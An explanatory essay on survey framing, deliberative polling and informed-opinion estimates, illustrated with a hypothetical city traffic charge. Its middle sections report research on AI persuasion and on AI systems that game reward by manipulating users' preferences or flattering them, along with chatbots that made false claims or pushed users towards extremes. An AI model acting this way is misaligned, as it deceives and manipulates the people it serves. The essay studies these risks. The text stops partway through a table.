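In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people if nobody acted. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two per cent chose the certain programme. Another group chose between a programme under which 400 people would die and a programme with a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 per cent of them chose the certain programme.

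The two versions are logically equivalent because saving 200 of 600 people means losing the other 400. Students who read the second version had no extra reason to gamble, so the wording explains the difference in choices between the groups. But this equivalence is easy to lose. For example, someone who takes "200 people will be saved" to mean "at least 200" has a reason to prefer the certain programme in the first version only.

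Other frames stress different considerations. *A Source of Bias in Public Opinion Stability* (Druckman, Fein and Leeper, 2012) cites an experiment about a hate group that wanted to hold a public rally. People who had read an editorial about free speech were more willing to allow the rally than people who had read one about risks to public safety. Both editorials gave relevant reasons, so readers who changed their minds may have found an argument convincing. Likewise, if residents respond differently to "a charge that pays for buses" and "a charge on driving to work", they probably have reasons on both sides, and the city can't dismiss either answer as a mistake.

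How much such frames matter depends on what else people hear. *Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combined 138 experiments on political framing and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions. The effects were small in more realistic studies, where frames competed, and effects on behaviour were negligible. A survey question that mentions both the buses and the cost of driving should therefore sway people less than one that mentions only the buses. Records of behaviour may be less sensitive to framing than survey answers, but they don't always show what people prefer. A resident who drives to work because there is no bus hasn't expressed a preference for driving.

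### Asking random halves

The city can measure the effect of wording by giving each version of a question to a random half of its sample. The mix of residents in the two halves differs only by chance, so a gap too large for chance to explain must come from the wording. Suppose 58 per cent of one half support "a charge that pays for buses" and 44 per cent of the other support "a charge on driving to work". With 500 people in each half, the 95 per cent margin of error on the difference is about 6 points, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 14.

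The gap also shows that at least 14 per cent of residents would support the charge under one description and oppose it under the other. If the bus wording never turns a supporter into an opponent, 44 per cent support the charge either way, 42 per cent oppose it either way, and 14 per cent change their answer with the wording. Averaging the two halves would give 51 per cent support, but that majority depends on the city having used each wording equally often.

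The same design can test a change over time. If support falls by 13 points in month 4 under both wordings, the wording didn't cause the fall. If it falls much further under one of them, the accident may have changed how residents react to that description. The margin of error on the difference between the two falls is about 9 points, so the city would need a large difference to be sure. When the city has to replace an old question, it can ask both versions for a month and measure how much the new wording shifts the results.

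Giving each wording to a random half of residents shows only the average effect of the wording. If one version attracts some residents and puts off just as many others, the two halves will give similar results. To detect these opposing effects, the city could ask the same people both versions a few weeks apart. Some people would change their answers anyway, so the city should also ask a comparison group the same version twice. Any additional changes in the first group would be due to the wording.

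### Rankings that no wording reverses

A test of this kind can show that wording matters without showing which answer to use. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a rule that avoids choosing between frames. An analyst may rank option *x* above option *y* for a person only if that person never chooses *y* when *x* is also available, however the choice is framed. Thoma defends this rule for people whose ends conflict.

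Suppose two residents choose among an $8 charge, a $5 charge and no charge, and the city describes the choice once in terms of clean air and once in terms of cost:

| Resident | Order under the clean-air wording | Order under the cost wording | Rankings that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $5, $8, none | $5, none, $8 | $5 above $8, and $5 above none |
| Ben | $8, $5, none | none, $5, $8 | No rankings |

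For Ana, the rule recommends the $5 charge, and the city doesn't have to settle whether she prefers an $8 charge or no charge. For Ben, the rule makes no recommendation. In the disease problem, the gap between 72 and 22 per cent implies that at least about half of the students would have switched programmes if the wording had changed, and the rule can't rank the two programmes for any of those students.

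Adding another wording can remove rankings but never restore them, so the city can conclude less as it tests more wordings. An opponent of the charge could also write a description alarming enough to reverse almost anyone's ranking. Bernheim and Rangel let analysts exclude choices people made when they misunderstood the options, but someone then has to judge which descriptions mislead.

The rule also does not distinguish a good argument from a trick. If a resident supports the charge after learning that it pays for buses, their earlier opposition still cancels the new ranking. The rule therefore makes most sense for equivalent wordings, where residents learn nothing new between answers.

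### A first frame that lasts

People may have encountered the frame that shaped their answer long before they took the survey. In a Patriot Act experiment by the political scientists Chong and Druckman, people with strong opinions held to the first argument they had read, but the researchers had led them to form those opinions. Druckman and colleagues tested whether this also happens when people choose what to read.

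Researchers recruited 547 students and other adults for four weekly sessions on whether the American government should provide health insurance for everyone. In the first session, some participants read two articles that supported government insurance because access to care was unequal, and others read two that opposed it because of its cost. In the last session, each group read two articles making the opposite argument. People in an earlier test had rated the two arguments as about equally effective.

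The groups differed in what they read during the two weeks in between. Some read only unrelated articles, and some also read more articles making the argument they had started with. Others had 15 minutes per session to choose freely among 35 articles, of which four made the first argument, four made the opposing one, and the rest covered other arguments or subjects. This table gives average support for government insurance on a seven-point scale, after the first session and after the last:

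| Reading in the middle two weeks | Favourable articles first, opposing last | Opposing articles first, favourable last |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated articles | 5.43, then 4.47 | 3.75, then 5.35 |
| More of the first argument | 5.63, then 5.40 | 3.50, then 3.82 |
| Articles of their own choice | 5.56, then 5.19 | 3.74, then 3.95 |

People who read only unrelated articles between the first and final articles ended up favoring the side they had read last. Those who chose their own reading mostly kept the view the first articles had given them. In each of the middle sessions, they read about one more article for the first side than for the other. They also became more certain of their opinions and rated the final articles less effective than the control group did. Participants who had read both arguments in the first session, or neither, chose evenly between the two sides.

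Each of the two free-choice groups in the table had only about 44 people. The result is firmer for those who started with the opposing articles. They finished a full point below the control group, which read only nonpolitical articles in all four sessions. Those who started with the favourable articles finished only slightly above the control group, and chance could explain that difference. Druckman and colleagues also expect weaker effects on issues that people care about less than health care, because few people would look for more to read.

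Even so, the experiment gives another reason to be wary of treating a steady opinion as an interest. A resident may oppose the charge in every survey because the first article they saw about it was hostile and they then chose similar ones. Changing the wording of the monthly question wouldn't reveal this, because the opinion is already firm by then. The city can't randomise the news, but it can randomise which argument comes first in its own announcements and track the two groups' opinions for several months.

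### How far a conversation moves people

An AI agent may be the first to explain an issue to its user, and it can also answer the user's objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025) measured how far such conversations can move opinion. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models, which argued for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, the models shifted opinion by 8.3 points when told only to be as persuasive as possible, and by 10.6 points when told to supply facts and evidence.

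Facts seem to be the main reason these conversations work. Each additional claim that a fact-checker could verify was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Information about the participant's views and background added less than half a point. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so people who changed their minds hadn't necessarily become better informed.

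*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the persuasiveness of newer models and people. In the first study, AI moved opinion by about 13 points, elite competitive debaters by 8 and members of the public by 5. The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and stood to win up to £1,000. Coaching narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared only when the researchers made it match their average reply length, about 50 words, and their average response time, a minute and a half. This suggests that the AI wins by supplying more information, faster.

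The shifts are smaller on matters where people already have firm views. Before the 2024 US presidential election, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, according to the commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that supporters of the opposing candidate moved by roughly two to four points out of 100.

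Much of the effect fades, but some lasts. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* reports that about a third of the shift in Lin and colleagues' experiment remained some weeks later. In the 2025 British experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of one model, GPT-4o, remained after a month. A monthly survey could therefore partly reflect conversations that residents had before the previous survey.

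Conversations can also change what people do, whereas framing alone has little effect on behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on political behaviour. In the 2026 comparison with human persuaders, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

The chatbots in these experiments had instructions to persuade, which an interviewer working for the city should not have, so the figures probably overstate the effect of an ordinary interview. A closer comparison is a randomised experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, which *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites as evidence of AI influence. People who wrote with the help of a language model that favoured one side shifted their own views on policy. An agent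 that drafts an opinion for its user to approve, as agents on Habermolt do, might have a similar effect.

### Measuring the system's own effect

The city can measure how much its interviewing agent changes support for the charge by giving a random group of residents a conversation on an unrelated subject, as the 2026 British experiments did, and asking everyone about the charge afterwards. If support is 57 per cent among residents who discussed the charge with the agent and 50 per cent among the others, the conversation raised support by 7 points. Asking both groups again a month later would show how much of the increase lasts. The comparison group must be random because residents who choose not to use the agent may differ from those who do.

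A single test is not enough if the software changes. In the 2025 experiments, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version. A supplier could therefore change the city's results by updating a model between month 3 and month 4 without changing its name. To check for this, the city could keep the old version running for a random half of residents during the changeover.

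Once the city has found an effect, it should read a sample of the conversations. If the agent correctly told residents where the money from the charge goes, their new answers may be better evidence of what they want than their old ones. If it exaggerated the danger of side streets, the new answers are based on a false belief.

A warning before the conversation may reduce the agent's influence. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested two warnings on random groups, a general one and one that described the particular motives of the AI they were about to meet. It found that the intervention helped protect people against political persuasion by AI. But a warning that makes people resist persuasion could also make them ignore accurate information, so the city would need to check whether warned residents still learn basic facts about the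 charge.

### When a system can change its own score

Nobody has to instruct a system to persuade for it to learn to do so. If developers score it on how satisfied people are, and its actions can change what satisfies them, it can earn a higher score by changing them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse this problem by extending the Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions. In the standard model, each action *a* leads from one state of the world *s* to another and earns a reward *R*. Carroll and colleagues add θ, which stands for the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action can now change θ as well as the world, and θ determines how the person values the action. If each step is scored by the preferences of that moment, the total is

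*U* = Σₜ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁; θₜ)

In one example, Bob doesn't want a recommender system to show him conspiracy theories. By his present preferences, seeing the first one is worth −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each later one at +100. After three theories the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and it grows with each further one. A system that maximises this total will turn Bob into someone he didn't want to become, because he will give the theories high scores once he has changed.

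One response is to score the system by different preferences. Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what an aligned system should maximise:

| Definition | How it scores an action | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person's preferences at that moment | It rewards turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
| Final reward | By the person's preferences at the end | It ignores every objection the person had along the way |
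| Initial reward | By the person's preferences at the start | It can lock in old preferences, or pursue them after the person has come to hate the result |
| Natural shifts reward | By the preferences the person would have had without the system | It gives no credit for helping someone improve on those preferences, and can still reward unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | By current preferences, but the system must leave their development as it would have been without it | It often permits only inaction |
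| Myopic reward | By the immediate reward alone | It still rewards clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | By one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | The designer has to choose that set, and serving it can still change the person |
| ParetoUD | The result must be at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences the person could come to have | It often permits only inaction |

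Under the first two definitions, the system gains by making a person easy to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues compare the first definition to recommender systems that learn from clicks, and the second to chatbots that learn from ratings people give after reading a reply. Flattery can raise those ratings.

Fixing the preferences in advance removes the system's incentive to change people so that they end up satisfied, but it doesn't stop the system from changing them. In a version of Parfit's poet example, Derek wants above all to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial preferences will urge him to become a poet and to remain one, however unhappy he becomes. Scoring by natural shifts, which uses the preferences he would have had without the system, has the same result because he would have kept the ambition.

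Looking only one step ahead would protect Bob, because the first conspiracy theory loses 100 points and the system would not count the later gains. But it would also favor clickbait, since people click now and lose trust in the recommendations later. A longer horizon includes that loss of trust, but it also includes the gains from converting Bob, so no single horizon is safe in both cases.

The two strictest definitions rule out unwanted influence by forbidding too much. Under ParetoUD, the system may influence people only if all their possible selves would accept the result. This resembles Bernheim and Rangel's rule, with possible selves in place of frames, but ParetoUD resolves disagreements in favour of doing nothing, while their rule leaves them undecided. It is also hard to say what doing nothing would mean for the traffic charge, because keeping it and suspending it would both shape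 what residents come to like.

The examples are deliberately simple. They prove each definition can fail, but not how often it would fail in practice. The failures don't depend on poor measurement, because Carroll and colleagues assume the designer knows exactly how preferences will change. The numbers alone are not enough to judge which influence is acceptable. The figures in Bob's case could equally describe a resident who hates their first bus journeys and then comes to love the bus, and many people would think the system had helped that resident.

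### Two proposals from 2026

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that designers should accept that AI will influence people and limit how it does so. They draw on earlier research in psychology and economics and sketch a formal model, but they don't test it on people or in a simulation. The model separates the system's actions from the way it presents information and options, so it covers both persuasion and framing. It also separates changes in what people believe from changes in what they want.

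Kanwal and Tran then propose limits on how the system may change a person. One limits conflict between the person's immediate wants, practical goals, sense of identity and values. If *D*ₜ is the amount of conflict at time *t*, and γ, which is at most 1, can give later conflict less weight, a policy is acceptable only if

Σₜ γᵗ*D*ₜ ≤ ε

Someone still has to choose ε, the amount of conflict to allow, and decide how to measure *D*. Another limit requires that the person doesn't reject what happened when they look back with their final preferences. On its own, this has the same weakness as final reward, because Bob the conspiracy theorist would approve of what happened to him. Kanwal and Tran therefore also want protection against manipulation, which the system would have to rely on mainly in a case like Bob's.

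Tomašev and colleagues study a slower kind of influence, using equations and simulations with no data from real people. Each of 1,000 simulated users has an AI assistant that estimates the user's values with a moving average:

*M*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − λ)*M*ₜ + λ*V*ₜ

*V* is the user's values, *M* is the assistant's estimate of them, and λ is how quickly the assistant learns. The assistant also pulls the user towards its estimate with strength α. Meanwhile, conditions in society keep changing, and users adapt to them at a rate *w*. For a single user in a society that changes by a constant amount *v* at each step, the user's values eventually trail behind by

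(α + λ)*v* / (λ*w*)

When λ is 0.1 and *w* is 0.05, a user whose assistant has no influence (α = 0) lags 20 steps behind society. Raising α to 0.1 increases the lag to 40 steps. A faster assistant adds less to the lag, which is 24 steps when λ is 0.5 and α is still 0.1.

The distance between the user and the assistant's estimate is *v*/λ, however strongly the assistant influences the user. A user can therefore find that the assistant still understands them well while both fall further behind, which Tomašev and colleagues call a trust trap. An analyst who looked only at the user's answers would see steady values and might conclude that the moving average was working well, when the assistant had helped keep them steady. Comparing the user with similar people who had no assistant could reveal the assistant's influence.

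These results follow from the model's assumptions, above all that an assistant pulls people towards their own past values. The persuasion experiments don't show that assistants do this, because the chatbots in them argued for positions the researchers had assigned. Another assumption is that adapting to society is good for the user. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't always true, and that a strong attachment to older values could protect people in a society that was eroding human rights.

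## Asking again after people have learned and discussed

If residents' answers depend on which argument they heard first, the city can let some of them hear both sides and then ask again. The political scientist James Fishkin proposed a method for this, *deliberative polling*, in 1988. According to Participedia's *America in One Room* (2024), Fishkin's centre at Stanford and its partners have since run more than 150 such polls in over 50 countries and jurisdictions. Such a poll would give the city a measure of considered opinion to compare with the 43 per cent from month 4.

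### How a deliberative poll works

1. Organisers draw a random sample of the public and give everyone in it a questionnaire before they have seen any material.
2. Participants receive a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal. A committee of people with different views on the subject checks it for accuracy and balance.
3. Participants discuss the proposals in small moderated groups, to which the organisers assign them at random.
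4. Each group agrees on questions to put to a panel of experts or politicians who disagree with one another.
5. Everyone fills in the questionnaire again, in private.

Citizens' juries and assemblies try to agree on a recommendation, but participants in a deliberative poll don't, so they have less reason to go along with the majority.

Whenever possible, a control group answers both questionnaires and does nothing else. Suppose the city starts a deliberative poll in month 4 and finishes it in month 6. Support rises from 43 to 60 per cent among participants, but it also rises from 43 to 53 per cent in the control group as the accident fades from the news. Deliberation then explains only 7 of the 17 points participants gained.

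### America in One Room

In September 2019, shortly before the presidential primaries, 523 American registered voters met in Dallas for a long weekend called America in One Room. In groups of about 13, they discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. Another 844 people formed the control group. Both groups rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). Fishkin's team classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarised, meaning that most Democrats and most Republicans with an opinion took opposite sides, and at least 15 per cent of each party chose opposite ends of the scale.

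On 20 of the 26, the two parties' average positions moved significantly closer together over the weekend. Some shifts were as large as 40 percentage points, among Republicans on the most hardline immigration proposals and among Democrats on the most ambitious redistribution plans. The control group hardly changed. Participants moved to the right on the economy and to the left on the other four subjects, so the process didn't push them the same way on everything.

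Most of this movement had faded when the researchers asked the questions again ten months later, in July 2020. They averaged each person's answers on the 26 proposals into a single score. Participants' scores had gone much of the way back to where they started, and the comparison with the control group no longer showed a clear effect. *The Lasting Effects of Deliberation on Civic Engagement*, a summary from Stanford's centre for research on democracy (CDDRL), also describes the effects on policy views as significant only in the short term.

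Yet a year after the weekend, the two groups planned to vote very differently. Just before the 2020 election, the control group preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump by 3.8 percentage points, and the participants preferred Biden by 28.2. The researchers attribute the difference to a "civic awakening". By the summer of 2020, participants were following the campaign more closely than the control group, were more likely to think their opinions were worth listening to, and knew more about which party controlled each house of Congress.

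The measured effects are too small to explain a gap of that size. If nearly everyone chose one of the two candidates, a 24-point difference in Biden's lead means his share was about 12 points higher among participants. The weekend's shift in policy views raised the estimated chance of choosing Biden by only about 2 points, and the other signs of awakening had no significant effect on that choice in the pre-election survey. People who spend a long weekend discussing politics may also differ from people who only answer questionnaires, although the two groups did about equally well at the start on most political knowledge questions.

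### What remained after three months

A later event in the series, on democratic reform, had more lasting effects. More than 500 people deliberated online, and the organisers surveyed them again about three months later. Helena's *America in One Room*, a report by one of the organisations behind the event, gives these percentages for the whole sample:

| Opinion | Before | After | Three months later | Change remaining |
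|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore felons' voting rights on release from prison | 50 | 65 | 58 | About half |
| Audit a random sample of ballots in each election | 57 | 64 | 64 | All |
| Don't let parties challenge voters' eligibility at polling places and counts | 49 | 72 | 59 | Less than half |
| Let voters rank the candidates in congressional primaries | 44 | 53 | 49 | Just over half |
| Keep electing representatives from single-member districts | 46 | 40 | 39 | All |

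Some of the lasting changes also narrowed the gap between the parties. Republican support for restoring felons' voting rights rose from 35 to 57 per cent and was still 48 per cent three months later. Democrats were more sceptical than Republicans of ballot audits, but their support rose from 43 to 55 per cent over the three months. Helena reports only policy changes that were still significant at the follow-up, however, so the table can't show how many of participants' new opinions lasted.

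The two follow-ups may conflict less than they seem to. If half of a change fades every three months, only about a tenth remains after ten months. The 15-point rise in support for felons' voting rights would have shrunk to less than 2 points, which a survey of 500 people could easily miss. The 2019 participants may also have returned to their old views faster because they went home to a bitter presidential campaign over many of the issues they had discussed.

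Results for younger voters don't settle the question. In July 2024, 430 first-time voters deliberated in Washington, with another 250 as a control group. Support for a $15 federal minimum wage fell from 62 to 48 per cent over the weekend, according to Participedia. Siu, in *The Long-Term Effects of Deliberation Among First-Time Voters*, followed the participants before and after that year's election and found "some persistent opinion changes", including more commitment to bipartisan solutions on energy and the environment. That description would fit both of the earlier patterns.

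### Whether an opinion that fades is the better guide

Suppose 60 per cent of participants support the traffic charge at the end of a deliberative poll, but only 45 per cent do a year later. Fishkin thinks the first result was good advice when the participants gave it, because a consultation is meant to find out what people think when an issue is fresh and they have engaged with the competing arguments. Afterwards they forget, go back to their usual friends and news sources, and hear new and perhaps one-sided accounts. Some reversion is to be expected and doesn't discredit the earlier judgement, just as a juror who has since forgotten the evidence may still have reached the right verdict.

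The opposing view is that people return to the opinion they really hold once they are back in daily life. A weekend of discussion, like the accident, brings unusual considerations to mind, and its effect wears off in the same way. The comparison with a juror is also imperfect, because jurors don't have to live under their own verdicts. Residents will pay the charge every day and judge it by the opinion they hold then.

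The 2019 data give the opposing view a little support. Participants' votes matched their policy views more closely than the control group's votes matched theirs. This difference was largest for views reported in July 2020, after most of the reversion, and smallest for views reported at the end of the weekend. July 2020 was closer to the election, so views from then should predict votes better. But timing can't explain why participants' original views also predicted their votes slightly better than their views at the end of the weekend did.

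Which view is right for the traffic charge depends on why people changed back, and the city could test this. After a year, it could remind a random half of the participants of the main arguments on both sides and then survey everyone again. If the reminder brings support back to 60 per cent, people had probably changed back because they forgot the arguments. If it makes no difference, they may have weighed the same arguments against a year's experience of the charge, and their later answer would be the better guide.

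The philosopher Cristina Lafont raises a further difficulty, which Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues discuss in *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*. If deliberation changes participants' minds, many people who didn't take part will disagree with the result and won't feel represented by it. One answer is that the result shows what the whole public, including those people, would think under good conditions. Like any appeal to informed preferences, this attributes to people an opinion they don't have. It is especially unconvincing to a driver who has already heard and rejected the participants' arguments. Fishkin and colleagues also suggest publicising the participants' reasons or, better still, letting far more people deliberate. Either would at least give that driver a chance to reply.

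### Why people change their minds

A considered opinion deserves more weight if people reached it through good arguments than if they drifted towards their group's view. In *The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change*, Westwood (2015) analysed 75 hours of transcripts from an online deliberative poll in January 2004 to see which had happened. The 264 participants, in 15 groups, could hear but not see one another. Coders recorded whom each statement addressed and how well the speaker justified it. About three-quarters of the statements to a particular person had at least a reasonably developed justification, compared with about 41 per cent of those to the whole group.

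Westwood then counted the justified arguments that each person received from peers who were more liberal or more conservative on the issue. On all four issues, each argument from a more liberal peer was associated with a shift of 0.21 to 0.34 points in the liberal direction on a five-point scale. Each argument from a more conservative peer was associated with a shift of 0.06 to 0.10 points the other way on three issues, and had no clear effect on the fourth. Gains in factual knowledge barely predicted changes in opinion. People were not consistently drawn toward their group's middle position, since their initial distance from it mattered on only two of the four issues.

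Measurement error could account for part of the result about arguments. Someone whose first answer is accidentally too conservative will have more peers to their left, so they will probably hear more arguments from that side. Their next answer is likely to be more liberal even if nobody persuaded them. Westwood's model controls for each person's party and distance from the middle of their group, but not for which side of the middle they were on.

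The finding about knowledge is also narrow, because it comes from quiz questions about public affairs and the candidates' positions. In a poll on climate and energy, Fishkin and colleagues found that people who came to agree more with factual statements about climate change also moved further towards supporting action on it. This link was stronger among participants than in the control group. The new beliefs may have changed people's policy views, or people may have adjusted their beliefs to fit those views. Information alone doesn't seem to be enough, though. In earlier deliberative polls that tested the parts of the process separately, people who received only the information changed little or not at all.

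Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, tested for conformity in another way. If everyone in a group moves halfway towards the average, they end up closer together but in the same order, and the keenest supporter is still the keenest. If people respond individually to the arguments, some will overtake others. A statistic called Kendall's τ measures how much of the order survives. For every possible pair of participants, it checks whether the one who gave the higher score before the discussion still does so afterwards:

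τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The larger of the two polls compared this way, on rules for virtual worlds, had 6,342 participants in 32 countries and a control group of 6,101. Participants' order changed more than the control group's on 69 of the 71 questions. The median τ was 0.248 for participants and 0.296 for the control group, which means that about 38 per cent of pairs changed order after deliberation and about 35 per cent did so when people only answered twice. The effect is consistent but small, and either new convictions or more erratic answers could have produced it.

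Changes in the amount of disagreement are better evidence against a general tendency to move towards the group's view. Participants' opinions moved further apart on 28 of the 71 questions, while opinions in the control group moved slightly closer together on almost every question.

Goyal and colleagues also used a language model to rate 6,232 statements from a 2021 poll of 617 people, held with American colleges and universities. The model rated how far each statement supported the proposal, how well the speaker justified it, and whether it added anything new. A one-point rise in a group's average support, on a scale from 0 to 2, was associated with a shift of 1.6 points in its members' opinions on a scale from 0 to 10, or about 1.2 points among those who had not spoken on the proposal. The association was stronger in groups that justified their statements better, but novelty made no difference.

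The researchers take this as a sign that people adopt well-reasoned arguments. But arguments scored higher for justification if they included examples and anecdotes, which can be vivid without being good evidence. A group that moves towards a view after repeatedly hearing familiar points in its favour might also be conforming. This poll also had no control group, so the briefing may have changed people's minds before the discussion began.

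### Deliberation with AI

Venues and trained moderators are expensive, so most deliberative polls have only a few hundred participants. Software can do some of the moderator's work. In Fishkin and colleagues' climate poll, 962 people in 104 groups met on a self-moderating video platform that uses some AI. It gives each speaker 45 seconds, prompts people who haven't spoken and intervenes when someone is uncivil. Each group votes on whether it has discussed a proposal enough to move on. Participants rated the platform at least as highly as others had rated human moderators, and they changed their views significantly on 66 of 72 questions. Almost all the changes were towards doing more about climate change. The platform influences who speaks and for how long, but people still supply the arguments and answer the questionnaire.

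The Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, has a larger role because it writes the group's conclusions. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, for instance 32. A second model predicts from each member's opinion how they would rank the drafts. The system combines these predicted rankings like votes in an election and shows the group the leading drafts. The members rank them and criticise the winner, and the system uses their criticisms to write and select new versions. Finally, the members choose between the original winner and the revised one. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

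In experiments in Britain, participants endorsed the machine's statements more than those written by human mediators. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56 per cent preferred the machine's statements. Groups were also less divided afterwards. The first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but the revised statements tended to give minority views more weight than that.

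Most people can endorse a statement without having formed a considered opinion. The procedure has no panel of experts, and participants write to the software instead of talking to one another. The software also chooses, from many wordings, the one it predicts people will like best, so some of the endorsement may be a framing effect. Residents who are split 55 to 45 over the traffic charge might nearly all endorse a statement calling for clean air and fair prices, but the city still wouldn't know whether to keep the charge. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites a more basic objection from Volpe, who argues that Habermas himself didn't think deliberation should be steered towards consensus.

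Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, argue that AI should help people deliberate without reaching conclusions for them. They distinguish finding agreement among positions people have written themselves from generating a consensus statement, which risks replacing people's judgement with the machine's. The distinction is useful but not sharp. Participants can criticise and vote on the Habermas Machine's drafts, and a program that only sorts people's own statements still affects which ones others see.

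Either kind of system can misrepresent people. Enríquez and colleagues cite evidence that language models' summaries under-represent minority views and depend on the order of the contributions. They also cite experiments in which chatbots that agreed with their users made them more extreme and more certain, yet the users thought those chatbots were unbiased. High satisfaction among participants is therefore weak evidence that a discussion went well. They recommend judging systems by the quality of deliberation instead. They also approve of a chatbot that reduced extreme positions by asking people to explain their own arguments. Designers should be careful about treating that reduction as success, since a moderate answer isn't necessarily better considered.

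All of these methods still require people to read, write and come back. Low and colleagues try to remove this requirement by having agents deliberate for absent users.

### Estimating informed opinion without a discussion

A cheaper method doesn't involve any discussion. The analyst uses an ordinary survey to estimate what people would say if they knew more. The political scientist Larry Bartels did this for American presidential elections in *Uninformed votes* (1996). The survey has to record people's opinions, their personal characteristics and how much they know about politics. The analyst then fits a model such as

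P(support) = Φ(*a* + *bK* + *cX* + *dKX*)

*K* is a person's knowledge, from 0 to 1, and *X* stands for characteristics such as age, income or driving to work. The function Φ converts the total into a probability. The last term lets the effect of knowledge vary between groups. For example, knowledge might make drivers more favourable to the charge and cyclists less so. After fitting the model, the analyst sets *K* to 1 for everyone, leaves their other characteristics unchanged, and adds up the new probabilities.

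Suppose 48 per cent of residents are drivers, and half of each group know a lot about the charge:

| Group | Support among people who know little | Support among people who know a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 20 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Other residents | 75 per cent | 85 per cent |

Actual support is 0.48 × 30 + 0.52 × 80 = 56 per cent. Estimated informed support is 0.48 × 40 + 0.52 × 85, or about 63 per cent.

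Bartels tested the idea that voters who know little still vote as if they were informed, either because they use shortcuts such as party labels or because their errors cancel out. Neither made up for the lack of knowledge in the six elections from 1972 to 1992. Bartels later wrote in *The Irrational Electorate*, an article in The Wilson Quarterly, that people's actual choices fell about halfway between fully informed choices and coin tosses. The errors didn't cancel out completely, and sitting presidents did almost five percentage points better than they would have done with a fully informed electorate. The political scientist Scott Althaus applied the method to policy questions from 1988 and 1992 and found that low and uneven knowledge made the public look more progressive on some issues and more conservative on others.

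The method assumes that drivers who know little about the charge would, if they learned more, think like the drivers who already know a lot. But the two groups may differ in other ways. Some drivers may have read about the charge because they already cared about clean air. Teaching the rest about the charge wouldn't give them that concern, so the estimate of 63 per cent would be too high. Adding more characteristics to the model helps only if the survey measured the ones that matter.

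The American data show some evidence of this problem. For the elections from 1992 to 2008, the method produces shifts that don't fit several reasonable predictions about how knowledge should affect votes. These shifts may be due less to political knowledge than to the psychological traits of people who follow politics. The usual statistical test for an effect of knowledge is also too easy to pass. The number of adults in a person's household should have little to do with how they vote, yet using it in place of the knowledge score significantly improved the model's fit in three of the five elections.

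The results also depend on what the model includes. In a version that covers turnout as well as vote choice, more knowledge appears mainly to raise turnout and strengthen people's existing leanings. Some people would switch candidates, but most of those switches would cancel out.

The advantage of a deliberative poll is that real people learn about an issue and then answer for themselves. The city could use one to check the cheaper method. If the model predicts 63 per cent support but only 57 per cent of participants are in favour at the end, the informed residents in the survey probably differ from the others in more than knowledge. The city would do better to find that out before using the model every month.

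## Choosing whether to defer, smooth or discount

The city needs a rule for turning figures on public opinion into a decision about the charge, whether those figures come from its monthly survey, a deliberative poll or an estimate of informed opinion. Rules that sound equally reasonable can lead to different decisions from the same eight surveys.

### The same surveys under different rules

Suppose the city keeps the charge when its measure of support is at least 50 per cent and suspends it otherwise. If the city defers, it uses the latest survey as that measure, so it suspends the charge in month 4, when support is 43 per cent, and restores it in month 6, when support is back at 53 per cent.

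A standard way to smooth is *exponential smoothing*, which updates a running average each month:

*m*ₜ = λ*x*ₜ + (1 − λ)*m*ₜ₋₁

Here *x*ₜ is the latest survey, *m*ₜ is the new average and λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the latest survey. With λ = 1 the city simply defers. With λ = 0.2 the latest survey gets 20 per cent of the weight, the one before it 16 per cent, the one before that 12.8 per cent, and so on. The AI assistants in Tomašev and colleagues' simulation estimated their users' values in this way. If the city starts from the 54 per cent of month 1, it gets these averages:

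| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 54 | 51 | 56 | 43 | 45 | 53 | 55 | 52 |
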